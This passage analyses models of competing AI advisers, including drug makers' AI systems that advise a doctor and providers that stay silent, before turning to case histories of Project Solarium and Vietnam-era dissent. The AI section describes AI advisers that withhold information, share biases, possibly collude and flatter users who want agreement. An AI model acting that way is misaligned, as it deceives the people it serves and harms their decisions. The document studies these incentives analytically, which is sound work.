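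Collina and colleagues also computed the equilibria of small versions of this selection game, with at most six companies. The user sometimes got only the guaranteed minimum, but she usually did better. In most cases she gained significantly when a second company joined the first.

The condition could hold because all the companies aim at the user's true preferences and miss at random, so that their errors average out. Collina and colleagues derive a formula for how many companies would be enough. With three actions and ten states of the world, 355 companies with independent errors would keep the simple average within 0.1 everywhere with 95% confidence. Fewer might be enough, especially with well-chosen weights, and the condition has had some support in tests on ratings and survey answers. But there are far fewer than 355 frontier developers, and errors they share would not average out. The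 condition could also hold because the companies have opposed interests.

### A doctor and two drug makers

Collina and colleagues illustrate opposed interests with a doctor who consults AI systems that drug companies have built or sponsored. Each system favours good treatment, but also its sponsor's drug. The researchers argue that these biases cancel if all the relevant companies take part, because every drug has one manufacturer. This is right when the doctor is choosing among drugs, but not when she might prescribe nothing.

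Suppose a doctor who knew everything the AI systems know would value no treatment at 0.7, drug 1 at 0.6 and drug 2 at 0.5 for a certain patient. Each maker's AI adds 0.3 to the value of its own drug.

| Option | Doctor | Drug 1's AI | Drug 2's AI | Average of the two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Drug 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Drug 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

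Drug 2's AI ranks the drugs in the wrong order, but the average restores the true order and the true gap of 0.1, because it overstates each drug's value by the same 0.15. It does not overstate the value of the no-treatment option, which therefore drops from first place to second. A doctor who followed the average would give drug 1 to a patient who needs no drug.

Weighting the two AIs differently doesn't help. To rank no treatment above drug 1, drug 2's AI must have more than twice the weight of drug 1's AI, but to rank it above drug 2, drug 2's AI must have less than twice the weight. The best possible result is a three-way tie, at exactly twice the weight. Competition cancels opposing biases, such as each maker's preference for its own product, but not biases the advisers share, and both of these advisers favour prescribing. A third drug company's AI would add the same bias. Adding an insurer's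 AI with a bonus of 0.3 for no treatment would restore the whole ranking, since all three options would then gain 0.1 on average. George's custodian similarly had to look for somebody senior who believed in keeping the troops at home.

The doctor may still get good advice from the two drug makers, because they act strategically and don't just submit scores. The maker of drug 2 would rather she prescribed nothing (0.7) than drug 1 (0.6), so it has a reason to tell her that this patient needs no drug. But suppose the doctor can't distinguish such patients from others who do need treatment, and prescribes each drug to half of them. Each maker then averages 0.7, the same as it would get from no treatment, so it gains nothing by telling her. The doctor averages 0.55 when she could have had 0.7. Her loss of 0.15 is the most the theorems allow here, since the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is 0.075.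 If the bonus were larger than 0.3, both makers would prefer to keep her ignorant, even without an agreement between them.

AI companies presumably share some interests of this kind. For example, they all want people to consult AI systems often, so none gains much by telling a user that her question needs a human expert.

### Many users and one policy

A company with millions of users competes for many people's decisions. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the selection game to many users who want different things. It compares companies that can commit to a different conversation rule for each user, as a chatbot with a memory might, with companies that must offer everyone the same anonymous rule, as happens with models that anyone can download.

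Personalization protects users. The theorem requires that each company's utility be roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, and that each user's utility be roughly a weighted sum of the parts that concern her. Under these conditions, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned system, because a company can improve its offer to one user without changing what it tells anyone else. The earlier argument therefore applies to each user separately.

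With a single anonymous rule, the same condition allows equilibria in which no AI provider reveals anything useful. For example, suppose two firms are looking for oil that lies under one of ten sites. Drilling at the right site is worth 1 to a firm, drilling at a wrong one is worth 0, and not drilling is worth 0.2. Two providers know where the oil is. The first wants firm A to find it, but wants even more for firm B not to drill. The second has the same preferences with the firms swapped. Anything a provider tells one firm it also tells the other, so each provider would lose more than it gained by revealing the site. Both stay silent, and neither firm drills, so each gets 0.2 when it could have had 1. If the providers could personalize their advice, each would tell the firm it favours, and both firms would find the oil.

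Collina and colleagues show that the guarantee can be restored in the anonymous case under a stronger condition. The utility of each company that the guarantee relies on must be roughly a weighted sum of the users' utilities, and every user must have positive weight with at least one of these companies. There must also be a rule that is best for all users at once, such as telling them everything. Where no such rule exists, a company can personalize by using the first round to ask who the user is. The providers in the oil example fail the stronger condition because each wants one of the firms to miss out. Even when the condition holds, a new user can break it. In another of their examples, a company tells its only user everything until a second user arrives whom it would like to keep inactive. The company then tells neither user anything, and the original user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3.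 Personalized guarantees still hold when such a user arrives.

Personalization helps here only because companies compete. According to earlier work cited in the paper, a single adviser who can speak privately to each listener can exploit each one. A user of a personalized system must also judge its advice by herself, because other people may have experienced a different rule.

### What the models leave out

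All of these guarantees concern the advisers' motives. In the original game, every system has access to the same facts, so competition cannot correct them if they are wrong or incomplete. The sequel allows companies to know different things, but its benchmark counts only information that the relevant companies share. The guarantee can therefore hold even if something known to only one company never reaches the user.

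In practice, a user's inattention would do more damage. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their user has to draw correct conclusions from everything she hears, and that equilibria of such games are very hard to compute. Quantal response allows for some mistakes in choosing, but not for a user who reads only one page of each answer. According to Janis, Rusk kept his subordinates' objections from the group before the Bay of Pigs invasion, and changing those subordinates' incentives would not have got their views past him.

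These models also leave out collusion. An equilibrium only has to hold when one company at a time changes its strategy, and each game is played once. Companies that deal with the same customers for years could learn that exposing a rival's omissions leads the rival to expose theirs. The assumption that companies commit to fixed rules may also become less accurate. Collina and colleagues expect that models without commitment may fit AI agents better as the agents carry more memory between sessions. In Krishna and Morgan's model, experts can't commit to anything and reveal everything only under favourable conditions.

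Finally, all these models assume that the principal wants to make the right decision. The results would change completely if the principal wanted approval instead. In the version where the user picks a single adviser, for example, companies compete by offering what she values. If she values agreement, as some principals do when they pick advisers, companies would compete by flattering her.

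## Case history: Eisenhower's Project Solarium, 1953

In the summer of 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower had three teams spend about six weeks developing rival strategies for the Cold War, and then heard all three presented in one day. The exercise, Project Solarium, is probably the most admired contest between advisers that an American president has held. But historians disagree about whether Eisenhower was looking for the best strategy or already had one and wanted his officials to accept it.

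### The quarrel over strategy

Stalin died on 5 March 1953, six weeks after Eisenhower took office, and the new administration had not agreed on how to deal with the Soviet Union. President Truman's policy had been containment, which meant stopping Soviet power from spreading and waiting for it to weaken. The Republicans had campaigned against containment as defeatist. Their talk of liberating countries under Communist rule came largely from John Foster Dulles, who became Secretary of State. The advisers also disagreed about money. *Project Solarium* (Smith, Clayton and Bray, 2025) puts defence at 68% of federal spending in 1952, and Treasury Secretary George Humphrey wanted to cut it substantially.

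On 8 May Dulles argued his case to Eisenhower in the solarium of the White House. Hudson (2023), in *Solarium at 70*, recounts the conversation from a book by the historian Richard Immerman and Robert Bowie, who then ran the State Department's planning staff. Dulles thought time was working against the United States. He wanted to warn the Soviets that crossing a certain line could mean general war, and to win territory back from Communism. Eisenhower disagreed about time and thought some version of containment could still work. He ordered a study of the alternatives instead of overruling Dulles on the spot.

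### How the contest was designed

Robert Cutler, the special assistant whom George later treated as the nearest thing to a custodian, wrote down the design the next day in a memorandum that Smith and colleagues reprint. He asked each team to prepare its alternative as an advocate prepares a case for court. Each team had to cover every part of planning a major campaign, including troops, money, casualties, timetables, relations with allies, and what to do with a territory after winning it. Cutler ran the preparations with Walter Bedell Smith of the State Department and Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. A separate panel under General James Doolittle worked out the teams' terms of reference.

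The plan attached to Eisenhower's *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State* (1953) gave the teams nearly equal resources. They would hear the same briefings from the Joint Chiefs, the CIA, the State Department and three other bodies, and share an adviser on logistics and another on costs. They could question experts from any department, who would know only that they were helping with a War College project. The panel would hear and criticise two rehearsals. Each team ended up with seven members.

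Because all three teams used the same intelligence, they could all make the same mistakes. Michael Gallagher, who studied that intelligence, found it incomplete and inconclusive, as Allen Dulles admitted. According to Hudson, Gallagher also found that the teams' intelligence experts relied on their own speculation. That speculation could at least differ from team to team.

The planners chose members to suit each strategy. They wanted people with experience of psychological and subversive operations to argue for "rollback", or pushing Soviet power back. For containment they proposed George Kennan, the diplomat who had formulated the policy under Truman and whom Dulles had since dismissed from the State Department. Smith and colleagues write that all the leaders personally believed in their alternatives, but give only Kennan as an example. In Eisenhower's plan, Major General James McCormack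 was an ordinary member of the team that would draw a line against Soviet advances, and Admiral Richard Conolly was only a reserve for the rollback team. Both became leaders, although the planners had first proposed other people, so their convictions may not have been the reason they were chosen.

The teams worked in the basement of the National War College in Washington. The plan called for frequent joint sessions to exchange ideas, and the State Department's *United States National Security Policy* lists notes from a plenary session on 26 June. Each team therefore had some chance to learn what its rivals would argue and prepare an answer, although Smith and colleagues describe the teams as isolated from each other until they presented to the National Security Council.

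### Three cases

In *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)*, Lay (1953) circulated summaries that representatives of the teams had approved. The summaries show how far apart the teams were.

| Team and leader | Strategy | Whom does time favour? | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Kennan | Build up the non-Communist countries and wait for Soviet power to decline | The West, if it stays strong | About $40 billion or somewhat more in the long run |
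| B: McCormack | Threaten general war if Soviet-bloc forces advance beyond the bloc's borders | The West, if it can keep the peace | No figure; no promise of long-term savings |
| C: Conolly | Weaken and disrupt the Soviet bloc by every means short of starting a general war | The Soviet Union, until the West acts | About $60 billion at first, below $45 billion by 1958 |

Conolly's team openly accepted that rollback carried a greater risk of general war. It expected the allies to object, so it proposed to reveal the full plan to them only gradually, as successes came. The plan called for using atomic weapons in Korea if fighting continued there. The team argued that its strategy would be the cheapest in the long run because it was the only one that would end the Cold War.

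Kennan's team defended the existing policy but also proposed negotiating the reunification of Germany, with foreign troops leaving the country or withdrawing to enclaves that could be supplied by sea. Kennan later recalled that his team had been free to disagree with its assigned position.

McCormack's team looked for a line that would protect only the areas essential to American security. It found no satisfactory one and put the line along the existing borders of the Soviet bloc. The historian H. W. Brands later complained that the team had never made the line clear. Its location was clear, but the team had not settled how large an attack would start a war. It ruled out trifling border incidents and otherwise relied on the President and the public to recognise aggression when they saw it. The team also described its policy as a support for existing policies and was willing to accept many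 of the other teams' recommendations. In effect, Eisenhower had two complete strategies to choose between and a threat he could add to either.

The teams hardly disagreed about money. According to Lay's summaries, all three agreed that the danger of national bankruptcy did not set the limit on defence spending. Kennan's team recommended keeping taxes at their current level or raising them. No team argued for much cheaper defence, although Humphrey, who would be in the audience, believed in it.

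At least two other options had no team. One was preventive war, possibly beginning with a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. A fourth team would have studied it, but the plan for that team was quietly dropped early on, and it is unclear by whom. McCormack's team considered preventive war briefly and rejected it. The other was détente, a negotiated relaxation of tension. The historian Melvyn Leffler has pointed out its absence. Kennan's team thought that a more peaceful world would eventually require formal agreements with Moscow, but it did not build its strategy around them.

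The people who set the questions bear much of the responsibility for these gaps. Cutler recalled in his memoirs that Dulles had sketched the three alternatives. The teams could revise their own strategies, but they had no authority to create another team. Few people would regret the lack of an advocate for preventive war, but the missing case for cheaper defence mattered more because the administration still had to argue about it after the teams had finished.

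### 16 July and the path to NSC 162/2

Eisenhower set aside a whole day for the presentations. According to Cutler's *Memorandum for the Record*, he wanted each team to have two hours and all questions to wait until the end, so that they wouldn't cut into the later presentations. The minutes of the National Security Council (1953) list the Vice President, the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury, the Joint Chiefs and the director of the CIA among those present, so the officials who would have to carry out the strategy heard the same arguments as the President.

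According to Cutler's record, Eisenhower said after the questions that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one, and asked what the United States would do with a defeated Russia. He warned that asking too much of a free people for too long would require controls that turned the country into a garrison state. He also said the United States had to persuade its allies to go along with it. All of this counted against rollback, though Cutler did not record him rejecting any of the three plans.

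This speech later became famous, but the story depends on memory. Cutler's record consists of seven short points, and the State Department's editors found no fuller account of the meeting. Andrew Goodpaster, an officer on Conolly's team who became Eisenhower's staff secretary, said in 1980 that Eisenhower had summed up the reports without notes for at least half an hour. He also said that Kennan had credited the President with "intellectual ascendancy over every man in the room". Goodpaster repeated this in front of Kennan in 1988, and Kennan did not object.

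Eisenhower thought the similarities between the plans mattered more than the differences, and he asked the teams to try to combine the best features into one policy, but they refused. Kennan's and Conolly's teams in particular disagreed about what the Soviets intended, and after six weeks together they knew they could produce only a watered-down compromise. When Cutler told him this, Eisenhower "seemed very put out" and left Cutler to work out what to do. The refusal is good evidence that the disagreement was real, since people merely playing assigned parts would presumably have found it easier to agree.

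Cutler had his staff summarise the presentations for the Council, which discussed them on 30 July. A paper dated the same day combined ideas from all three teams. William Pickett, the historian who requested the release of the Solarium files, traced most of the paper to Kennan's team, including a strong retaliatory force and support for friendly nations centred on Japan and Germany. He credited McCormack's team with the idea of a public warning that invading certain areas would mean general war, and Conolly's with that of limited aggressive actions against Soviet-dominated areas.

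The Council's Planning Board, which Cutler oversaw, then had to settle the remaining disputes. The Joint Chiefs and others wanted a rapid military build-up, while Humphrey and the budget director thought the country could not sustain the cost. The Joint Chiefs also carried out their own study, so Solarium was only one source for the strategy paper NSC 162/2, which the administration completed at the end of October. The paper's aim was to meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the American economy or undermining the country's values and institutions. The resulting strategy, known as the New Look, kept containment but relied more on nuclear weapons, which were cheaper than conventional forces.

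Smith and colleagues write that the exercise went from inception to presidential decision in just over six weeks. According to the minutes, however, the Council only discussed the presentations and sent them to its staff. Smith and colleagues also claim that separate teams with bold strategies help prevent a diluted mixture. Solarium did end in a mixture of strategies, mainly containment.

### A better strategy or a more united administration?

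Pickett's tracing is the most direct evidence that Solarium improved the strategy, because it suggests that even the losing teams affected the policy. But it cannot show that the additions were improvements, or that the Planning Board would not have thought of them anyway. Gallagher argues instead that the exercise helped by slowing the administration down and exposing its assumptions. Kennan similarly thought its main use was to make officials reexamine what they had been doing. These benefits are plausible, but nobody measured them.

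Some critics doubt that the strategy was good. Brands argued that the New Look soon ran into trouble because the Soviets expanded their own nuclear programme. The political scientist Ionut Popescu pointed out that defence costs kept rising, which Eisenhower had not intended. In 1953, a fourth team could have examined the cost of defence.

The other main interpretation is Immerman's. He wrote that Eisenhower "stacked the deck" so that Solarium would produce the result he wanted. Eisenhower had already told Dulles on 8 May that he thought containment could work. By Bowie and Immerman's account, he was behind the decision to have Kennan lead the containment team instead of Paul Nitze, the main author of Truman's more military and expensive version of containment. Goodpaster said in 1982 that Eisenhower had put him on the rollback team to moderate it. Bowie recalled that the President wanted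 officials to hear the arguments and then hear him say, "This is the way it's going to be."

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The list of members that Eisenhower approved in May still included Nitze as an ordinary member of Kennan's team, so Eisenhower can't have been determined to keep him out. The same list recommended Goodpaster as a "brilliant military planner" and did not mention moderating anybody. Bowie and Goodpaster were recalling the exercise decades later, after working for Eisenhower. Eisenhower worried about the cost of defence, yet all three teams concluded that the country could afford it, so if he biased the exercise, he did so to favour containment and not to limit spending.

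The two interpretations are compatible. Eisenhower probably leaned towards containment, heard a serious case for rollback from people who had spent weeks on it, and was not persuaded. The documents can't show whether that case had a real chance of changing his mind, though the conversation of 8 May suggests the chance was small.

The exercise may have had more effect on Eisenhower's officials than on Eisenhower himself. Dulles had to sit through a long defence of containment by Kennan, whom he had dismissed, and Kennan enjoyed having saddled him with the policy. A debate held in front of the people who must carry out a decision can make them more willing to do it, which answers part of Destler's complaint about George's theory. But such a debate could also unite an administration behind a president who was leaning towards a bad policy.

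### Later imitations

Eisenhower never repeated the exercise and left it out of his memoirs. Most of the documents remained secret until the mid-1980s. Hudson shows that Solarium's reputation grew as historians came to think better of Eisenhower, and later as commentators worried about American strategy during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2008 Michèle Flournoy and Shawn Brimley called for a new Project Solarium, and others have since done the same, but Hudson knows of no president who has held one. The US Army has used the name for conferences of senior sergeants.

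Congress came closest to repeating Project Solarium with the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which it created in a defence act for 2019. Three teams examined deterrence, persistent engagement with attackers, and international norms. The commission appears to have combined their work into "layered deterrence", with more than 75 recommendations. Smith and colleagues report criticism from James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who thought the original had worked better partly because it served one person. Eisenhower knew the subject well and had the authority to choose, while the commission's audience was Congress, whose hundreds of members had neither his expertise nor his power to decide.

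Smith and colleagues, who wrote their paper on a fellowship for British civil servants at Oxford, want governments to use the method on questions such as public health and climate migration. They argue that it forces people to confront trade-offs and lets them oppose a policy without seeming disloyal. It also takes little of the leader's time, since Eisenhower spent only about a day on it at the start and another at the end. They recommend trying it on one or two problems first, which is sensible given how little evidence there is. They also say Solarium arguably helped to prevent nuclear war, but no one has shown anything close to that.

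They also recognise that some of the original conditions would be hard to reproduce. Ministers have less control over domestic policy than Eisenhower had over defence, and a debate about public health could hardly take place in secret. Secrecy had helped the teams to be candid. When Eisenhower suggested presenting their work to congressional leaders, Conolly replied that he would have to sanitise 90% of his presentation and remove everything specific that made it valid.

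## Case history: dissent inside the Vietnam decisions, 1964 to 1968

Project Solarium's teams argued for six weeks and then broke up, but most officials who object to a policy have to keep working for years with the people who favour it. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, thought this helped to explain the Vietnam War. His article *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) appeared in *The Atlantic* in April 1968. He gave many causes for the war, among them exhausted officials and a State Department that had lost its best China experts in the McCarthy years. He also reported that the government had contained doubters all along, and tried to explain why they had made so little difference.

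### How doubters lose their influence

Thomson used the phrase "the domestication of dissenters" for what can happen when an official lets his colleagues know that he has doubts about a war. He wants to remain one of the group, and they want to feel that they have considered the other side, so nobody has a reason to push him out. They start asking for his view at meetings. He gives it and feels that he has fought for what is right, and they feel that they have been fair by listening. But they already know roughly what he will say, so they can discount it before he speaks. Thomson's own superior at the White House used to call him his "favorite dove", and Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed the sense of dignity and acceptance.

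The "effectiveness trap" keeps other doubters silent. An official's influence depends on his reputation for effectiveness, which he can lose by objecting too often. He lets one decision pass so that people will listen to him on the next, but then he faces the same choice. If he resigns, he loses whatever influence he has left, and an American official has no seat in parliament to return to. When Thomson told an older colleague about his doubts in early 1965, the colleague advised him to "steer clear of the whole Vietnam mess". Thomson stayed until 1966. His superiors assigned him to placate critics of the war, and he prepared a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* after losing a fight to put a question mark in the title.

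Thomson knew both mechanisms from experience. According to the Office of the Historian's *Proceedings of the NSC Working Group on Vietnam, November 1–December 7*, he also drafted the record of a White House meeting on Vietnam in November 1964, so he presumably saw some of the debate among senior officials. He was partly guessing about their feelings. His main example of a domesticated dissenter was George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, and he wrote "I assume" when he said that Ball felt good after speaking. Thomson conceded that the war might have grown faster if Ball had kept quiet or left earlier.

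### Ball's memoranda

Ball had worked with the French during their war in Indochina. He said in an interview that by early 1964 he was convinced the United States could never win, because Vietnam was peripheral to American interests and vital to the other side.

Ball (1971), in *Interview I*, an oral history for the Johnson presidential library, recalled dictating a memorandum of about 75 pages at home in the middle of the night, because he couldn't use his staff. It challenged every assumption of the policy. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he sent it on 5 October 1964 to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. It set out four options: carrying on as before, taking over the war, bombing North Vietnam, and working for a political settlement. Ball remembered McNamara treating it "like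 a poisonous snake", horrified that anyone would write such things down.

President Johnson didn't see Ball's memorandum for about three months, by Ball's account. Ball held it back because Johnson was busy with the election campaign, and gave it to the President's aide Bill Moyers over lunch around the New Year. Moyers passed it on. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and an assistant secretary of state, later wrote that Johnson had asked for the memorandum himself at a meeting on 3 October, but neither Johnson's diary nor Rusk's appointment book shows a meeting that day. If Ball is right, Johnson had not yet seen Ball's fullest argument against the war when officials were preparing the options for the bombing that began in February 1965.

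Thomson called the preparation of those options Johnson's "slow-motion Bay of Pigs". The President had asked for as wide a range as possible, and his advisers gave him bombing alongside two phony alternatives. Officials had earlier considered a wider range and made honest estimates, and the narrowing that Thomson described came afterwards. In October William Bundy had written his own memorandum containing "all the apparent heresies" he could think of, including letting the Vietnamese negotiate among themselves while Washington looked the other way. A working group took up his paper and Ball's on 7 November. Two weeks later Ford (1964) wrote in *Comment on the (Bundy) Vietnam Working Group Papers* that the CIA members found the group's intelligence judgements generally sound and "untrammeled by policy wish".

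After Johnson received the October memorandum, he told Ball that he had read it twice, and he insisted on arguing about it. Ball then wrote to him every few weeks, usually to oppose a new proposal to escalate. Johnson would challenge him on points from page nine or page fourteen without looking at the paper. Ball said that the President sided with him against McNamara and Bundy on two or three occasions, but approved the measure a couple of weeks later as pressure grew. Ball thought he had slowed the process. If so, he had some effect and Thomson's description is a little too harsh, but the evidence is Ball's own recollection, and he had spent two years on the effort.

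Johnson used to call Ball "my devil's advocate", and Ball resented the suggestion that he was playing a part. He believed that the White House spread this description after the columnist Joseph Alsop revealed that the October memorandum existed. The label made a real split in the government look like a routine exercise. It may also have made Ball easier to ignore, since experiments suggest that people respond differently to someone assigned to disagree than to someone who means it.

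Ball was caught in the effectiveness trap too, although he spoke up more than anyone else. In August 1964 he had helped win the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's approval for the Tonkin Gulf resolution, which gave Johnson broad authority to use force. His later memoranda accepted steps that he had opposed before Johnson took them. In *Interview II*, Ball (1971) explained that this was "tactically necessary" to keep any credibility with his colleagues. He admitted that someone who read only his mid-1966 papers might think he approved of much that had been done. *Going to War in Vietnam* (White, 2007) accordingly treats his opposition as going through phases.

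Ball also made it a rule to show every paper to Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, because he didn't want to deal with the President behind their backs. This was fair to them, but it gave his opponents a chance to stop a paper. During the bombing pause at the turn of 1966, he drafted a proposal for a secret approach to a six-power conference. The file copy is marked "Not sent", with Rusk's initials. Ball supposed that Rusk had opposed it so strongly that they decided not to bother the President with it.

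### The meetings of July 1965

On 7 June 1965 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, asked for a large, open-ended build-up of combat troops. About 75,000 Americans were already there. Ball answered with a paper dated 1 July, which Teaching American History reprints as *A Compromise Solution for South Vietnam*. He argued that if the United States accepted short-term setbacks before committing large forces, it could avoid "what may well be a long-term catastrophe". McGeorge Bundy, advising Johnson on how to handle the competing papers, suggested that he "listen hard" to Ball "and then reject his proposal", according to the University of Virginia Press' *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965*. This is an unusually clear description of domesticated dissent, and it came from the official who, under George's theory, would have been responsible for a fair debate.

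The main discussion took place on 21 July. Jack Valenti, a presidential aide, took the notes that appear in the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*. Before Johnson came in, one of the Bundy brothers proposed that Rusk follow the President's eventual speech with a statement of "total unanimity". Johnson arrived at 11:30 and asked what the alternatives were, then whether anyone opposed what McNamara's paper recommended.

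Ball said he had great apprehensions, but would be committed if the decision was to go ahead. When Johnson asked about another course, Ball said they could let the South Vietnamese government fall apart and negotiate, which would probably mean a Communist takeover. Johnson wanted to discuss this fully. "We have discussed it," Ball replied. "I have had my day in court." Johnson insisted on hearing more. He complained that Ball had pointed out the danger without proposing an alternative, and called everyone back that afternoon to hear one.

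| Ball's argument | The reply |
|---|---|
| Western troops probably can't beat guerrillas in the jungle, and the war will be long. | Henry Cabot Lodge, a former ambassador to Saigon: the United States has the seaports and can fight on its own terms. |
| As in Korea, casualties will wear down public support, and pressure to strike hard at the North will grow. | Rusk: there will be no great casualties unless China comes in. |
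| Failing to defeat guerrillas will hurt American prestige more than leaving. | Johnson: leaving would break the word of three presidents. Rusk and Lodge: it would encourage the Communists and risk a world war. |
| Washington should make demands that Saigon can't accept, so that Saigon asks it to leave. | McGeorge Bundy: this would be a radical switch without evidence that it is needed. |

Rusk was badly wrong about casualties, and Ball was right about the length of the war. But the replies to Ball were serious, because he admitted that South Vietnam would end up under Hanoi's control, and nobody in the room could prove how that would affect America's other allies.

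Ball had more potential support than is apparent from the notes. On 30 June McGeorge Bundy wrote to McNamara that Westmoreland's plan, which McNamara had by then approved, was "rash to the point of folly". Three weeks later, in front of the President, Bundy said he agreed with the main thrust of McNamara's case and that it was his staff's function "to argue both sides". He may have changed his mind, or he may have decided that the argument was over. Ball suspected that William Bundy also had serious reservations, but said that William never pressed them. Thomson's trap describes the Bundys at least as well as it describes Ball, who said what he thought in the meeting.

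At a midday press conference in late July, Johnson announced a troop increase close to what Westmoreland wanted, but he understated the numbers and said the policy had not changed.

### Did Johnson need to be told?

Thomson implied that better use of the doubters could have led to a better policy. *The Irony of Vietnam: The System Worked* (Gelb and Betts, 1979) draws on declassified White House and Defense Department documents to argue that policymakers understood the risks. The subtitle was only partly ironic. In their account, the government produced accurate warnings, but presidents continued the war because they thought the political alternatives were worse.

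*Misadventure Revisited* (Betts, 1983) gives several examples of dissent. In late 1965 McNamara privately estimated that the war might need 600,000 American troops by 1967, and admitted that even this "will not guarantee success". In 1967 Westmoreland and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Johnson that with current forces the war would continue as an indecisive "meat-grinder". They said it might last two more years with another 195,000 men. Johnson gave them 55,000. He expected the right to attack him for selling out Vietnam and the left for going too far, and he preferred a limited attack from both to an all-out attack from either. *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965* (McNamara, 1965) also rated the chances of success under existing conditions as small, and listed withdrawal as one of three possible courses.

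But a leader can know that the odds are poor and still misunderstand why. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, describes senior officials' hope that measured doses of force would bring Hanoi to negotiate. It found that this hope rested on a "significant underestimate" of North Vietnam's commitment to winning. Betts largely agrees, and adds that Johnson might have decided to leave only if he, McNamara and Rusk had known for certain in early 1965 that gradual pressure would fail. No dissenter could have given them that certainty, but Betts's view implies that their beliefs about Hanoi affected the decision, so a better argument about Hanoi had some chance of changing it.

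Betts also explains why military warnings carried less weight than they deserved. Some of Johnson's civilian advisers took the Joint Chiefs' gloomy estimates as a ploy to get more forces and protect their reputations in case of failure. The economists' models of biased experts predict this sort of discounting. The civilians' suspicion was reasonable, but it led them to dismiss correct estimates.

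Francis Bator, Johnson's deputy national security adviser from 1965 to 1967, goes further than Betts about the President's motives. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices*, he argues that Johnson knew Vietnam was a poor gamble and escalated to protect the Great Society, his programme of social and civil rights laws. In July 1965 Medicare and the voting rights bill were still before Congress, and under the Senate's rules 34 senators could keep a bill from coming to a vote. Johnson feared that southern Democrats and conservative Republicans would find those votes if he either abandoned Vietnam or openly asked the country to pay for a big war. So he sent the troops and hid the scale of the change.

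The documents support the claim about concealment. Cyrus Vance, McNamara's deputy, cabled him in Saigon on 17 July after three meetings with Johnson. He reported that the President intended to go ahead with 34 battalions and believed that a large budget request would "kill" his domestic programme. McGeorge Bundy prepared a list of reasons for keeping the request small, and Johnson crossed out the one that mentioned his legislation. In his notes of a meeting on 27 July, Bundy wrote that the President gave international reasons for his choice while "his unspoken object was to protect his legislative program".

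Bator's evidence is weaker on why Johnson escalated. He acknowledges that he has no "smoking guns", that he was fond of Johnson, and that he played no direct part in Vietnam policy. The historian Fredrik Logevall thinks Johnson could have withdrawn and kept the support of Congress, which Bator considers much too confident. Bator himself doubts that Johnson would have withdrawn even without a domestic programme to protect. The President's own account, *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops*, gives another motive, his conviction that a retreat would open the way to a third world war. A president is unlikely to admit in his memoirs that he fought a war to protect Medicare, but Johnson may have had both motives.

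If Betts and Bator are broadly right, another George Ball would have made little difference, because Johnson already believed much of what Ball told him about the odds. (John Burke and Fred Greenstein, who compared Johnson with Eisenhower, pay more attention to how each president used his advisers.) But Bator also describes an objection that could have mattered and that Johnson never properly heard. The Army's chief of staff and two other senior generals doubted Westmoreland's strategy of wearing the enemy down in the jungle, and wanted American troops to protect the villages where most people lived. McGeorge Bundy later said that the President had bargained "over a number, not over a use". Bator thinks Johnson would have learned of the generals' doubts if he had questioned the strategy, but he could hardly start an argument with his commander while concealing that he was going to war.

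### The review of March 1968

In late January 1968, during the Tet holiday, Communist forces attacked across South Vietnam. The offensive cost them heavily, but it shocked Americans who had heard optimistic reports about the war. The military wanted many more troops. Clark Clifford, a Washington lawyer and old associate of Johnson's, was taking over from McNamara as Secretary of Defense, and he persuaded the President to consult a group of former officials and generals known as the Wise Men.

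These men were not inclined to doubt the war. A similar group that Johnson consulted in 1965 told him to bomb and not to give an inch. Afterwards Ball, who was still in the government, told Dean Acheson (Truman's Secretary of State) and others that they were like buzzards sitting on a fence while young men died. By the time the group met in November 1967, Ball had left office and was a member himself. Everyone said his piece at that meeting, he recalled, and "I spoke my customary dissent; and that was the end of it."

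In March 1968 the members came to Washington the evening before they met the President. Officials from the State Department, the CIA and the military briefed them, much more gloomily than before, and George Ball was delighted that "people were at long last telling the truth". The next day several members told Johnson that the United States couldn't achieve its aims and had to reduce them. McGeorge Bundy, by then out of government, opened by saying he now agreed with Ball. Ball thought Acheson's change of mind affected the President most. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor as national security adviser, complained that the briefing had been unfair, and Johnson apparently asked the briefers to repeat it for him.

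On 31 March Johnson announced a partial halt to the bombing and said that he would not run for re-election. Hanoi agreed to talks, and Clifford set a ceiling on American troops. Ball believed that Johnson had really decided to settle for less than he had wanted before. But the change was limited. American forces still numbered 543,000 in early 1969, and the fighting went on for years.

Johnson had already heard most of these arguments from Ball. Ball's reasons were still worth reading, but Johnson had come to expect them from him, so his opposition, like the advice of Krishna and Morgan's extremists, was no longer informative. When Acheson and Bundy reversed themselves, Johnson learned that the evidence had become bad enough to move people who had supported the war. They also had no posts to protect, but that can't fully explain their reversal, since the outsiders of 1965 had also been free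 to speak and had recommended more bombing.

Clifford was not neutral. Ball denied that anybody had stacked the meeting, but he said Clifford was "hoping to God" the outsiders would change things. By Ball's account, Clifford had told Johnson as early as mid-1965 that the war would destroy his administration. Bator suspects that Johnson was well aware of Clifford's views when he appointed him. If so, Johnson may have been looking for a way to change course before the Wise Men offered him one.

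The politics had also changed. Betts writes that Johnson feared the hawks more than the doves until Tet. Earlier in March, Eugene McCarthy, a peace candidate, had won about 42% of the vote against Johnson in the New Hampshire Democratic primary. The 1968 review is poor evidence that a better process changes decisions, because new evidence, unexpected dissenters and a new political danger all appeared within about two months, and nobody can separate their effects.

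### What Johnson was weighing

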